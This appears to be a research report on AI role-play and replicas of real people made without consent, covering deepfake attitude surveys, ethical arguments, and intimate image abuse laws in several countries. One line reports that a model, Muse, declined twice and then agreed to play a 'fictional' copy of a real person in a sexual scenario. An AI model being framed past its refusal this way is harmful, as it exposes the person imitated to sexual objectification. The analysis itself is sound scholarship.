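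The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. About a quarter agreed or were neutral when asked whether it was legally and morally acceptable to make, view, share or sell sexual deepfakes of someone who had not consented, so the figure does not measure approval alone. *One in four unconcerned about non consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025), a summary by the campaign group CARE, reports that 60% of people in the same survey worried about someone making a deepfake of them.

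### When a label makes a difference

If people object to deepfakes mainly because viewers might believe them, labeling the videos as fake should make them less objectionable.

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos. Respondents considered pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for people who made them without consent. Labeling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. Non-pornographic deepfakes seemed substantially less wrong when they were labeled as fictional, or when they left out inherently defamatory conduct such as illegal drug use.

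This suggests that people object to a fake video of someone taking drugs largely because others may think it happened. With a fake sexual video, they seem to object to the use of the person in it, even if nobody is fooled.

The surveys differ on whether fake sexual images are as bad as real ones. In a follow-up study, Kugler and Pace found that people considered making and spreading deepfake pornography as harmful as spreading real sexual images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Umbach and colleagues' respondents rated the real images as worse. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since Kugler and Pace asked about harm and blame, while Umbach and colleagues asked what should be a crime. Kugler and Pace also asked about making and spreading a deepfake together, rather than separately. In both studies, people did not dismiss an image as harmless because it was fake.

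Most Americans also oppose non-sexual imitation, at least when the question is general. In a Boston University survey reported by Government Technology, 84% agreed that individuals should be protected from unauthorized use of their voice and likeness. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* adds that 81% wanted platforms to be required to remove unauthorized deepfakes. People can easily agree to protection from something "unauthorized" when the question mentions no competing interest, such as a nervous employee's wish to practise. The answers concern voices, images and public posts, and they don't show that 84% of people would mind an AI playing them as the boss in a practice salary talk.

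### How many people report being victims

In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them, and 1.8% admitted doing one of these things to someone else. The 2.2% figure excludes still images and people who were unsure whether a video was a deepfake. Intimate image abuse of all kinds, including abuse with real images, appears to be far more common. Umbach and colleagues cite earlier research in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in which about a third of respondents reported experiencing some form of it.

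Men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made such a video of them (1.6% compared with 0.7%), even though most deepfake pornography found online shows women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that some of the men were targets of sexual extortion, in which the blackmailer may never post the video.

Reported rates among teenagers are higher. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 6% of teens said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes and 10% personally knew a victim. The difference from 2.2% doesn't measure growth, because Thorn surveyed a different age group and did not limit the question to videos. CARE reports that 14% of respondents to the police survey in England and Wales had seen sexual deepfakes of someone they knew. If the people depicted did not know about the deepfakes, they would not appear in counts of self-reported victims.

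Umbach and colleagues warn that many victims may not know what has happened to them. One Danish respondent said it was hard not to wonder whether you have become "a victim yourself without knowing it." The problem would be much worse in a survey about private role-play, because the person being portrayed hardly ever finds out. If researchers asked a thousand people whether a former partner had rebuilt them as a chatbot, they would mostly count the former partners who had been caught or had confessed.

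### Opinions about conversational replicas

Two searches of arXiv found no surveys about text replicas of living people. The closest research concerns clones in general or chatbots of the dead.

*Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), which proposes a framework for therapeutic chatbots that copy their own users, cites an earlier paper on fears about clones. In that paper, *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023), Lee, Ma and colleagues name three fears. Roughly, "doppelganger-phobia" is the dread of having a double, "identity fragmentation" is the loss of a sense of being one coherent person, and "living memories" concerns what happens to relationships when people can talk to a copy of someone they know. The paper is speculative, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask in a survey than for estimating how many people have these fears.

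These fears seem to apply to text, since none of them requires a realistic picture or a deceived audience. Someone might dread a replica of themselves simply because a former partner can make it answer at any hour. *AI Automatons* (2025), a conceptual framework for systems that imitate humans, suggests that discomfort depends on who is imitated, which characteristics are copied and how closely. Discomfort may be particularly strong when the system reproduces something unique to one person. If so, people would mind a replica built from years of their messages more than a generic boss with their first name, which is plausible but would have to be tested in a survey.

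*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) comes closest to studying text role-play directly, because it examines what Character.AI users wrote about chatbots of the dead. Some users described these bots as a bittersweet comfort. One compared them to talking at a grave and imagining the reply, which people have always done. Others feared that the bot's version of a person would replace their real memories. A bot of a dead child provoked disgust, and one user called it "nasty as hell."

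These comments show that people who enjoy role-play can still think some of it is off limits, but they can't show how common each opinion is among Character.AI's users, let alone among people who have never used it.

*Remember You* (2026) reports interviews with people who use bots to reconstruct memories of someone who has died. Participants gave explicit consent and could skip questions or stop, and the researchers deleted identifying details when they transcribed the recordings. The people being imitated could not take part. If a bot imitated a former partner or a coworker, researchers could interview both the user and the person imitated, but they would have to avoid revealing to the latter that the replica existed.

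### How far findings about images apply to text

People can mistake an image for a record of something that happened. A private conversation with a replica doesn't mislead the user in this way, but its text is as easy to share as an image, and other people may then take it for a real exchange. The conversation therefore differs from an image mainly while it stays private.

Kugler and Pace found that telling viewers a sexual deepfake was fictional did not make it more acceptable, so much of the objection probably carries over to sexual role-play that deceives nobody. But even a labeled video shows what looks like a real person's body, and text does not. The experiment did not separate how much people minded the picture from how much they minded being put into somebody's sexual scenario. Kugler and Pace also report that people saw greater harm in a defamatory deepfake than in a defamatory written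 story, so the medium matters. The best guess is that most people would object to a coworker's erotic role-play about them, but less strongly than to a video.

The same findings are more favorable to rehearsing the salary talk. Survey respondents found non-sexual deepfakes considerably more acceptable when they were labeled, and a user who sets up a rehearsal already knows that the boss is simulated, which is what a label would tell them. A boss might still dislike being simulated, but the surveys give no reason to expect anything like the reaction to sexual deepfakes.

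Surveys about deepfakes are a poor guide to whether people would accept an AI replica of an ex. Someone can make a deepfake from a photo the person posted publicly, while the replica uses years of messages the ex sent to one person. Questions about fake videos don't measure how people feel about that loss of confidentiality, so the surveys could overstate how acceptable people find the replica.

The public bot is more like a shared image than a private one, and respondents judged shared images more severely. Labeling the bot should help if its content is harmless, but would not help if it gives out a home address, as the professor's case showed.

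### What surveys can settle

Surveys can establish what people expect, such as whether someone who sends a message to a partner assumes that the partner might one day load it into an AI model. Researchers can also measure how violated people would feel, and whether it would matter to them that the user left out their name, deleted the conversation or only wanted to prepare for a meeting. The answers would help a company predict which uses people are likely to resent.

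Surveys would not settle whether those uses are wrong. A boss may be offended that an employee practised an argument with a friend, yet the employee may have done nothing wrong. A majority's approval also could not serve as consent from a particular coworker who would hate it. We need ethical argument to decide how much it should matter that someone feels violated.

The answers may also depend on whose position respondents imagine. Brigham and colleagues asked people to imagine being depicted, while Umbach and colleagues asked respondents about crime as observers. Users of a replica may see it differently from both. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a later survey by Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who had committed such abuse often saw it as a joke, though the people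 depicted were presumably less likely to.

A survey of role-play could measure this difference. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), which studies how people want AI agents to share personal information, randomly assigns respondents to imagine sending the information, receiving it or being its subject. Researchers could similarly ask half their respondents to imagine rehearsing a pay meeting with a simulated boss, and the other half to imagine an employee rehearsing with a simulation of them. They could repeat the comparison for a former partner simulated from their messages and for a sexual scene. If the two halves agreed about the pay meeting but not about the former partner, a company would know that its users' opinions were a poor guide to what former partners would accept.

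## The ethical arguments about imitating someone who has not agreed

Whether the person being imitated has a fair complaint depends on what the user already owed them. Philosophers who write about imitation without consent have mostly discussed sexual deepfakes, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to private text.

### The permissive case

People write furious letters they never send, complain about a manager in a diary, and ask a friend to play the manager over dinner. Hardly anyone thinks they need the manager's permission. This suggests a simple argument for leaving the users of AI role-play alone:

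1. People may imagine, write about and rehearse with someone else without asking that person.
2. Private role-play with an AI model does not differ from these activities in any way that matters morally.
3. So people may role-play with a model without asking.

A related argument is that an act wrongs someone only if it harms them, so a conversation does not wrong the person being imitated if they never learn of it and nobody but the user sees it.

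The salary talk fits the first argument almost perfectly. The friend at dinner gets the same description of the boss that the model would and, unlike the model, might meet the boss one day.

The diary comparison fits an AI imitation of an ex less well. Rereading old letters is fine, and so is imagining a reply. But the AI is closer to an actor who is given years of an ex's letters, studies them, and answers in the ex's voice every evening. The ex could reasonably object to that, however discreet the actor was.

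The obvious comparison for the sexual scene is sexual fantasy, which most people accept. Neither argument supports the public bot, because strangers can talk to it.

The argument from harm also relies on the conversation staying private, but users take screenshots and companies have data leaks, as Secret Desires did. The harm from a leak depends on the content. A leaked salary role-play would probably embarrass the employee more than the boss, while a leaked sexual scene could humiliate the coworker.

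### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a puzzle about sexual deepfakes that he called the *pervert's dilemma*. It consists of three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong.
3. If the maker can never share the deepfake and the person can never find out about it, no morally relevant difference separates it from a fantasy.

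Anyone who accepts the third claim must either approve of secret deepfakes or condemn ordinary fantasies. The puzzle is at least as hard for the sexual scene, because erotic text seems closer to a fantasy than a realistic video does.

Öhman's solution depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is how much of the surrounding situation a comparison includes. The secret deepfake is no worse than a fantasy if we consider only the maker and the person depicted. The two differ once we include the society around them, because deepfake pornography is part of a system that degrades women as a group. Sexual fantasy in general is not part of that system, although particular fantasies may reflect it. Öhman therefore thinks the practice can be wrong even if a single secret video, considered alone, is not.

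The philosopher John Danaher was unconvinced by Öhman's argument. In *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), he pointed out that no existing deepfake is guaranteed to stay private, and said he might find one less objectionable if it were. He also thought Öhman was repeating a familiar feminist critique of all pornography. Defenders of that critique have to explain away pornography that seems to harm nobody, and the social meaning of pornography can change.

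They also disagreed about a man who draws pornographic pictures of women he has seen. Öhman thought this was probably different from making deepfakes, because such drawings are not a common means of oppressing women. Danaher replied that the critique could easily cover the drawings too. Erotic chat about a coworker lies between the drawing and the deepfake. On Öhman's view, whether it is wrong would depend partly on how common it is and who does it to whom, and nobody has measured either.

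Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, raises a different problem by imagining that the person in the secret deepfake is a rich, white, heterosexual man. Kirkpatrick suspects most people would still think the maker had wronged him. If so, Öhman may have explained why deepfakes are bad for women without explaining how they wrong the person depicted.

Öhman's solution also gives a single user little reason to stop, since one more private video hardly affects the system. A company has a better reason, because a rule about what a model will write applies to millions of conversations. If it allows sexual scenes with real coworkers, it is deciding about the practice as a whole, and it cannot excuse that decision on the grounds that each conversation has little effect.

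### Messages and the setting they came from

The ex's strongest complaint may be about privacy, not sex. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. The setting's norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

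Applied to private messages, the argument runs as follows:

1. People send private messages on the understanding that the recipient will use them only in certain ways.
2. Breaking that understanding wrongs the sender, unless there is a good enough reason.
3. The ex wrote to a partner, with no understanding that software would use the messages to imitate them.
4. So rebuilding the ex from those messages wrongs the ex, unless the user has a good enough reason.

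This argument counts against a public bot that gives out a neighbour's address. Everyone on the street may know the address, but telling it to strangers in a chat is different, as it was for the professor whom Florence imitated. The argument doesn't count against the salary talk, because employees do tell their friends that a boss is blunt and likes figures. It also gives little reason to object to the sexual scene, where the user may reveal only a name and a job, so anyone who thinks that scene is wrong needs another argument.

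One objection is that norms change. People have long shown an ex's messages to friends and asked what they meant. Many now ask a chatbot, and perhaps everyone will soon expect this. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new practice can be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting as well as the old one did. But intimate conversation depends on candour, and people would probably write less freely if they expected a partner to one day turn their messages into a replica.

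A user could also run the model on their own computer. No company would then receive the messages, but the user would still be putting them to a new use.

Brooke (2025), in *Clones in the Machine*, makes a similar point about public material. One research team downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users and built simulated versions of them to study misinformation. An ethics board decided that the team did not need consent because the posts were public. Brooke argues that posting publicly does not give others permission to build a replica that predicts what the poster would do next. A replica can also get the setting wrong, for example by making someone speak in a public thread as they did in a private group. These objections, if sound, apply more strongly to messages sent to a single person.

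### Control over one's own identity

Another argument for consent concerns how people present themselves:

1. People have a strong interest in deciding how they appear to others.
2. A replica that others can see or talk to makes someone appear in ways they did not choose.
3. So releasing the replica without consent wrongs them.

Kirkpatrick discusses two versions of this idea. De Ruiter compares spreading deepfakes to plagiarizing a person's digital persona. Story and Jenkins argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity. Both versions apply to the public bot, even an affectionate one, because it shows strangers what the neighbour is supposedly like. Under either version, a person has little ground to object to a replica that stays on one user's laptop. Story and Jenkins doubt that making a deepfake and keeping it private is inherently wrong.

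Kirkpatrick thinks that imitating people without their agreement can wrong them even if it does not harm them, and calls such cases *harmless wrongs*. A trespasser who enters your house, damages nothing and leaves without your finding out has still wronged you, because it was up to you who could come in. Secretly breaking a promise not to photograph someone is another example. Kirkpatrick argues that people have similar authority over whether others use their face or voice to generate things they never said or did.

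Kirkpatrick uses one case to test whether imitating someone without permission is a different wrong from lying about them. A deepfake copies, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed and released, so it reveals nothing new and shows only what happened. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, as a creditor would wrong a debtor by forging a cheque for exactly the amount owed. By the same reasoning, making a replica more accurate would not remove the need for permission.

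This could easily forbid too much, so Kirkpatrick separates *depiction* from *simulation*. Painting a celebrity from a photo is depiction, because the painter interprets the subject through their own skill. Deepfake software simulates a person by processing their features as raw material. A private fantasy is neither, even if a yearbook photo prompted it, because it exists only in someone's mind. Kirkpatrick can therefore escape the pervert's dilemma by denying its third claim.

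Kirkpatrick's argument is about faces and voices. Extended to text, it would count against the simulated ex, because the software generates new words from the ex's own. Rehearsing a salary talk with a simulated boss looks more like depiction. The comparison with a painter is imperfect, because the user writes only three sentences and the model produces most of the portrayal. But the model draws what it adds from its general knowledge of how bosses talk, not from this particular boss.

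The argument's weakness is that it starts from the intuition that secret deepfakes are wrong. Kirkpatrick admits that some people don't share this intuition and that the two sides have reached a stalemate. A comparison with trespass is unlikely to persuade a user who sees nothing wrong with having an AI model imitate an ex in private.

### Writing someone else's consent

Sexual content may need a separate argument. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that making pornography of a person requires their consent, whether or not it harms them. Agreeing to an act is not the same as agreeing to an image of it. If a host uses a hidden camera to film a couple having sex in a rented flat, the host wrongs them even though they consented to the sex.

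Benn doubts that privacy or defamation can explain what is wrong with sexual deepfakes. A fake made from a public photo reveals nothing about the person's actual sex life. A picture can also wrong someone without making them look disreputable, for instance by showing them as a victim. Benn instead traces the wrong to the image being *of* the person, either because people can identify them in it or because the maker used a photograph of them.

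Benn also applies the requirement to a wholly synthetic image if its maker intends it to be recognizable as a particular person. The sexual scene is similar, since the user names the coworker so that the character will be her. Text is not made from a photograph, though, and a rule that covered all text would also forbid an erotic diary entry about a coworker. Anyone who condemns the role-play but not the diary entry has to explain why the model's involvement makes a moral difference.

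One answer is that the model supplies her agreement:

1. Only the coworker can decide whether she agrees to sex.
2. In the sexual scene, the user and the model write her agreement for her.
3. So they take over a decision that belongs to her.

Kirkpatrick similarly objects that private deepfakes impose a sexual script the person did not authorize. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) call deepfake pornography "virtual domination", which Kirkpatrick explains as a form of sexual objectification aimed at specific women.

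A model that plays a coworker produces her agreement in what is supposed to be her voice, so the user can experience her willingness as a response, even while knowing that fictional consent is not consent. People who fantasize also imagine the other person agreeing, but they have to make up the agreement themselves. Having the simulated coworker refuse would not solve the problem, because the scene would either end or become an assault. A model can avoid speaking for her only by declining to play her. Muse declined twice before it agreed to play a "fictional" copy of Vanniall.

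This argument supports a model declining more strongly than it supports condemning everyone who asks. The user loses little if the model declines, since an invented coworker can do everything in the scene except be the real one. If the user would miss having the real coworker imitated, that imitation is also what she has most reason to object to.

### Whether practice changes the user

A replica could also affect the absent party by changing how the user treats them:

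1. What people practise shapes how they behave later.
2. Simulated people tend to give way more easily than real ones.
3. So users may come to expect the real person to give way too.

*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* examines how relationships with replicas might change a user's values and concerns. It distinguishes replicas built for a task from those built for a relationship. The replica in the salary talk is the first kind, and the replica of an ex is the second.

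This worry is most serious for the sexual scene. A user could spend the weekend with a simulated coworker who welcomes every advance, then see the real coworker on Monday. But ordinary fantasy might have the same effect, and nobody has tested whether role-play makes it worse. A simulated ex could make a user either more or less likely to contact the real one.

The first premise also supports rehearsal, since practice can improve how people handle a later dispute, as it did in the trial by Shaikh and colleagues. So the argument may be a reason to make simulated people push back rather than to ban them.

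### The principle of Danaher and Nyholm

In 2024 Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, set out five conditions for making and using a *digital duplicate*, their term for a partial digital recreation of a real person that can act at least partly on its own. They say a duplicate that meets all five is permissible. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes combining these conditions with enforceable legal rights.

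| Condition | What it requires | The four requests |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person knows who is copying them and why, can veto the result and can withdraw at any time | None meets it |
| Positive value | The duplicate does some good that others could recognize, even if only a little | Clear for the salary talk, arguable for the rest |
| Transparency | People who talk to the duplicate know what it is | Only the public bot is in doubt |
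| Mitigation | Someone takes reasonable steps to reduce the risks | Easy for a short description, hard for a large archive or a public bot |
| No need for the real person | The situation does not call for the person's actual presence | Met for practice, less clear for an apology to an ex |

Meeting the consent condition can involve keeping to agreed terms. Daniel Dennett agreed to a replica of himself on the terms that no third party would get access to it and that it would not outlive him. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) reports that the team deleted it after he died.

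The last condition doesn't fit the four requests well. Danaher and Nyholm had in mind cases such as a man who sends his duplicate to chat with his spouse every evening because he is busy. The spouse can expect him to be there himself, but a user usually has no such claim on a former partner, so the replica isn't taking over a duty the ex still has.

All four requests fail the consent condition, but that doesn't show that all four are wrong. Danaher and Nyholm say that meeting their conditions is *sufficient* to make a duplicate acceptable. They do not say it is necessary, and they allow that some uses may be more or less permissible.

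They also consider an objection very close to the salary talk, which is that if someone may throw darts at a picture of their boss on the bedroom door, they may also make a private duplicate of the boss for the same purpose. They reply that the duplicate would be difficult to keep private, and that recreating someone's identity takes more personal data than a dartboard does. This reply is good if the user uploads the boss's emails, but much weaker if the user types that the boss is blunt and will say the budget is frozen, which is less personal information than the picture contains.

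### Objections to requiring consent

Novelists base characters on people they know, and memoirists write about their parents, spouses and former friends. If they may do this in front of thousands of readers without permission, it is hard to see why a private role-play should need it. A defender of consent could answer that readers know a memoir is the author's own view and a former spouse can dispute it, while a replica produces new statements in the spouse's voice. But novelists invent dialogue too, so this answer cannot justify a general ban on playing real people from a description.

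The comparison does less to justify a replica of an ex, because writers have long disagreed about using other people's letters. In *The Dolphin* (1973), the poet Robert Lowell used and altered letters from Elizabeth Hardwick, the wife he had left. His friend Elizabeth Bishop admired the poems but told him he was violating a trust, and she objected to both the changes and the lack of permission. A replica also turns private letters into things their author never wrote. Unlike Lowell, the user need not publish the result, but Bishop's complaint about trust does not depend entirely on publication.

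A similar objection to requiring consent comes from therapy, where clients talk about absent people all the time. Empty-chair work would be nearly impossible if those people had to agree to it. A therapist has professional duties that a chatbot lacks, but those duties mainly protect the client. A mother has no more say over what her daughter tells a therapist than over what her daughter types to a model.

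A consent rule is hardest to defend when a survivor of abuse wants to confront a simulation of the abuser. The survivor would need the abuser's permission, and asking for it could be dangerous. The abuser also has a weak claim to control how the person he hurt portrays him. Even his messages to the survivor may deserve little protection, since someone who receives a threat has no duty to keep it private.

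A consent rule could make an exception for survivors of abuse, but an abusive ex can tell a model the same story a survivor would. The exception would therefore be safe only for role-play that gives a liar little. A private confrontation based on the user's own account qualifies, because a liar would just get an argument with an invented character. Allowing a lifelike replica built from someone's private messages would be unsafe, because a liar would gain more from it.

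An employer who claims to own an employee's work messages raises the opposite problem. Ownership would give the company a claim to what the messages say, such as a checklist for reviewing code, but would not by itself entitle the company to build a replica that produces new judgments that seem to come from the employee. Similarly, in the case of Kirkpatrick's forged cheque, being owed the money didn't entitle the creditor to the signature.

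A clause in the employee's contract may not be enough to establish consent. Benn notes that people often accept website terms without understanding them or having a practical way to refuse, and an employee who needs the job may be in the same position. Danaher and Nyholm list continuing to use a duplicate after the person it copies has lost the job as a form of exploitation. A company that wants only the expertise could use COLLEAGUE.SKILL's capability track alone.

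### Three positions

These arguments leave a reader with three defensible positions.

| Request | Allow unless harm is shown | Require consent | Judge by purpose and source material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary talk | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Rebuilt ex | Allow | Refuse | Refuse the archive, perhaps allow a short rehearsal from a description |
| Sexual scene | Allow if it stays private | Refuse | Refuse |
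| Public bot | Refuse if it deceives or endangers anyone | Refuse | Refuse |

Someone who would *allow role-play unless harm is shown* thinks that private conversation is close enough to private thought to be treated the same way. This position protects survivors and nervous employees, who would not have to explain themselves. Its main difficulty is the burden of proof, because the person being imitated is the one most likely to complain of harm but usually doesn't know about the role-play. A defender can reply that the same is true of diaries, which nobody proposes to restrict.

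People who would *require consent* think that a person has authority over their identity even when no one harms them. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, takes this view of language models personalized to imitate someone. In ScienceNews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, he says that people should always get consent before making one, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on the ethics. The position is much more plausible for models built from someone's data than for every conversation in which a model plays a boss. Applied to all role-play, it would forbid an employee from rehearsing a salary talk with a model, even though the boss could hardly object to a friend playing the same part at dinner.

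The remaining position is to judge role-play by its purpose and source material. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) support something like it in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*. They treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts and weigh harm, proportionality and values such as permission to use information. This approach can distinguish a description of a boss from an ex's archive, which neither of the other positions does. It has more trouble justifying a refusal of the sexual scene, which may use little information and cause no visible harm. For that, its defenders need to borrow the argument that nobody else may write the coworker's consent.

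Judging by purpose also means relying on what users say about themselves, and users can lie. The source material is harder to misrepresent. A user who wants to spend an evening with a simulated ex can call it a rehearsal, but supplying ten years of messages would make that claim doubtful, because a rehearsal seldom needs so many.

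## What intimate image abuse law covers

The sexual scene is the closest of the four requests to an existing crime. *Intimate image abuse* means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without their consent, including synthetic images. Several countries have toughened their laws against it since 2024, largely because of deepfakes. Nearly all of these laws apply only to images, so they do not cover a scene that the user and the model write entirely in text.

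### Publishing a fake in the United States

In October 2023, classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools to turn photos from the students' social media profiles into fake nudes. The students' families called for a federal law, as Miers (2025) describes in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. Congress responded with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on May 19, 2025.

The Act covers both real and fake images. To convict someone over a fake image of an adult, prosecutors have to show that:

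1. The image is a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person, made with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one.
2. The defendant knowingly published it through an online service.
3. The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
4. That person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and it is not a matter of public concern.
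5. The defendant meant the publication to cause harm, or it did cause psychological, financial or other harm.

Because actual harm is enough, someone who published the image as a joke can still be guilty. Consent must be affirmative and voluntary, and agreeing to have an image made does not count as agreeing to have it published. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult in order to intimidate, coerce or distress someone carries up to 18 months.

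The online element is easy to meet, since the Act's term for an online service covers most applications, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act does not define "publish", so it is less clear whether sending a picture to one friend counts. Making a forgery and keeping it is not an offence under the Act.

The Act also requires platforms to remove images. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly host user-generated content have had to provide a way to report intimate images published without consent. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person depicted, or someone authorized to act for them, has to find the image first, as Jennifer Crecente's father had to find the chatbot in her name. A chatbot service whose users publish characters could well count as such a platform,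 but one that only answers each user privately probably would not.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) was accepting complaints through a website. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered nudify tools and appeared to have no process for removal requests, and said that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited complaints from people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. Searches found no case in which the FTC had obtained a penalty, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will enforce the duty.

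### A right to sue

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let the person depicted sue. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would let a person depicted in a sexual forgery sue anyone who knowingly shared it, made or kept it intending to share it, or asked for and received it. This would apply only if the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that the person depicted had not consented.

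The bill would also cover some forgeries that the maker never meant to share. The maker would be liable only if they knew or recklessly disregarded both that the person had not consented and that making the forgery had harmed that person or was reasonably likely to. A successful claimant could receive $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The ten-year period for suing an abuser would start only when an adult victim reasonably discovered the violation, which matters because many victims do not know that a forgery exists.

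Labeling the image as fake would not be a defence. The bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm, and the Americans Kugler and Pace surveyed about sexual deepfakes took the same view.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reported on November 17 that it had stalled in the House of Representatives. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks where members of Congress stand, still lists it as awaiting a House vote. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

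### Making and requesting in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales is broader than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even for sharing. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, someone in an intimate state, such as naked or taking part in a sexual act. The offence applies only if the person did not consent and the sharer did not reasonably believe that they had. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm. Showing the image to one other person counts as sharing, and the offence also covers computer-made images that look like photographs or film.

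This basic offence carries up to six months in prison, or 51 weeks once a pending change to sentencing law takes effect. The maximum is two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists. A man who tells a coworker that he will circulate a fake nude of her can therefore be guilty without having made one.

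Since February 6, 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has also made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. The image has to look like a photograph or film of that person. The offence applies whatever the maker's motive, even if nobody else sees the image. The maker can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and the government must review this defence within two years.

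Asking for such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes the image, and wherever the recipient of the request is. This offence fits requests to human image-makers better than requests to AI models, because it covers requests addressed or available to a "person or persons". A user who gets a model to produce a sexual picture of a coworker has probably committed the creation offence. If the model refuses, the user may have committed neither offence, though a court could interpret the wording differently.

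Prosecutors must bring charges for creating or requesting an image within three years of the offence and within six months of receiving enough evidence. If someone discovers an image four years after the offence, it is therefore too late to bring charges, whereas the time limit under the DEFIANCE Act would start only at discovery. The creation and request offences apply only in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland are considering similar laws, according to SWGfL, a British online safety charity.

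Britain has also begun to target the companies that supply the tools. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offence since June 29 to make or supply a generator of purported intimate images, and the maximum sentence is three years. The offence applies if a reasonable person would think that the company supplied the product for that use. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people making such images with its product without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Act also introduces a 48-hour takedown duty similar to the American one.

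### The European Union and South Korea

The European Union's main criminal measure is Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women. It requires member states to criminalize publicly sharing intimate images of someone without their consent, and producing and then publicly sharing fakes that show someone in sexual activity. Both offenses require that the conduct be likely to cause serious harm. The directive also covers threats to do either in order to coerce someone, but it does not cover fakes that their maker keeps private. Member states have until June 2027 to adopt the necessary laws and may go further than the directive requires.

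A newer EU rule applies to the AI systems themselves. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes a regulation, in force since July 27, that amends the EU's AI Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that, from December 2, 2026, the regulation bans AI systems that create or manipulate non-consensual intimate material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the European Commission's original proposal did not contain the ban, and that the Council and Parliament each added a version during negotiations.

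The ban could affect general-purpose models as well as nudify apps, even if their makers built them for something else. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the version that negotiators agreed in May covered both systems built to create this content and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it.

South Korea's Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes is broader and covers audio as well as pictures. It prohibits editing or synthesizing recordings of someone's face, body or voice, against their will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or cause sexual shame. Since amendments in 2024, making this material has carried up to seven years in prison, even if the maker does not intend to share it. Knowingly possessing or watching it carries up to three. English law has no similar offence of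 merely watching a deepfake of an adult, the act that respondents to Umbach and colleagues' survey judged least harshly.

### The sexual scene in three forms

A user who saves the sexual scene and tells nobody about it may be committing a crime, depending on where the user lives and whether the model produces text, a picture or speech.

None of these laws applies if the model produces only text, even if the text uses the coworker's full name and describes her accurately. American law requires a "visual depiction", and English law requires something that looks like a photograph or film. Adding an ordinary portrait of her would not change this, because the portrait shows nothing intimate. James Florence's chatbots similarly combined the professor's name and image with sexual chat. If he had built them after these laws took effect, the laws would not have covered the sexual text, but they could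 have covered his fake sexual images.

If the model adds a sexual picture, its legal status depends on whether the coworker is recognizable in it. A user who uploads her photo may get a realistic fake nude, and making it would be a crime in England and Wales. In the United States, the user would commit a crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act only by publishing the picture or threatening to. A user who types only that she is tall, has red hair and works in accounts will probably get a picture of somebody who does not exist. That picture is unlikely to count as an image of the coworker, even if the accompanying text names her.

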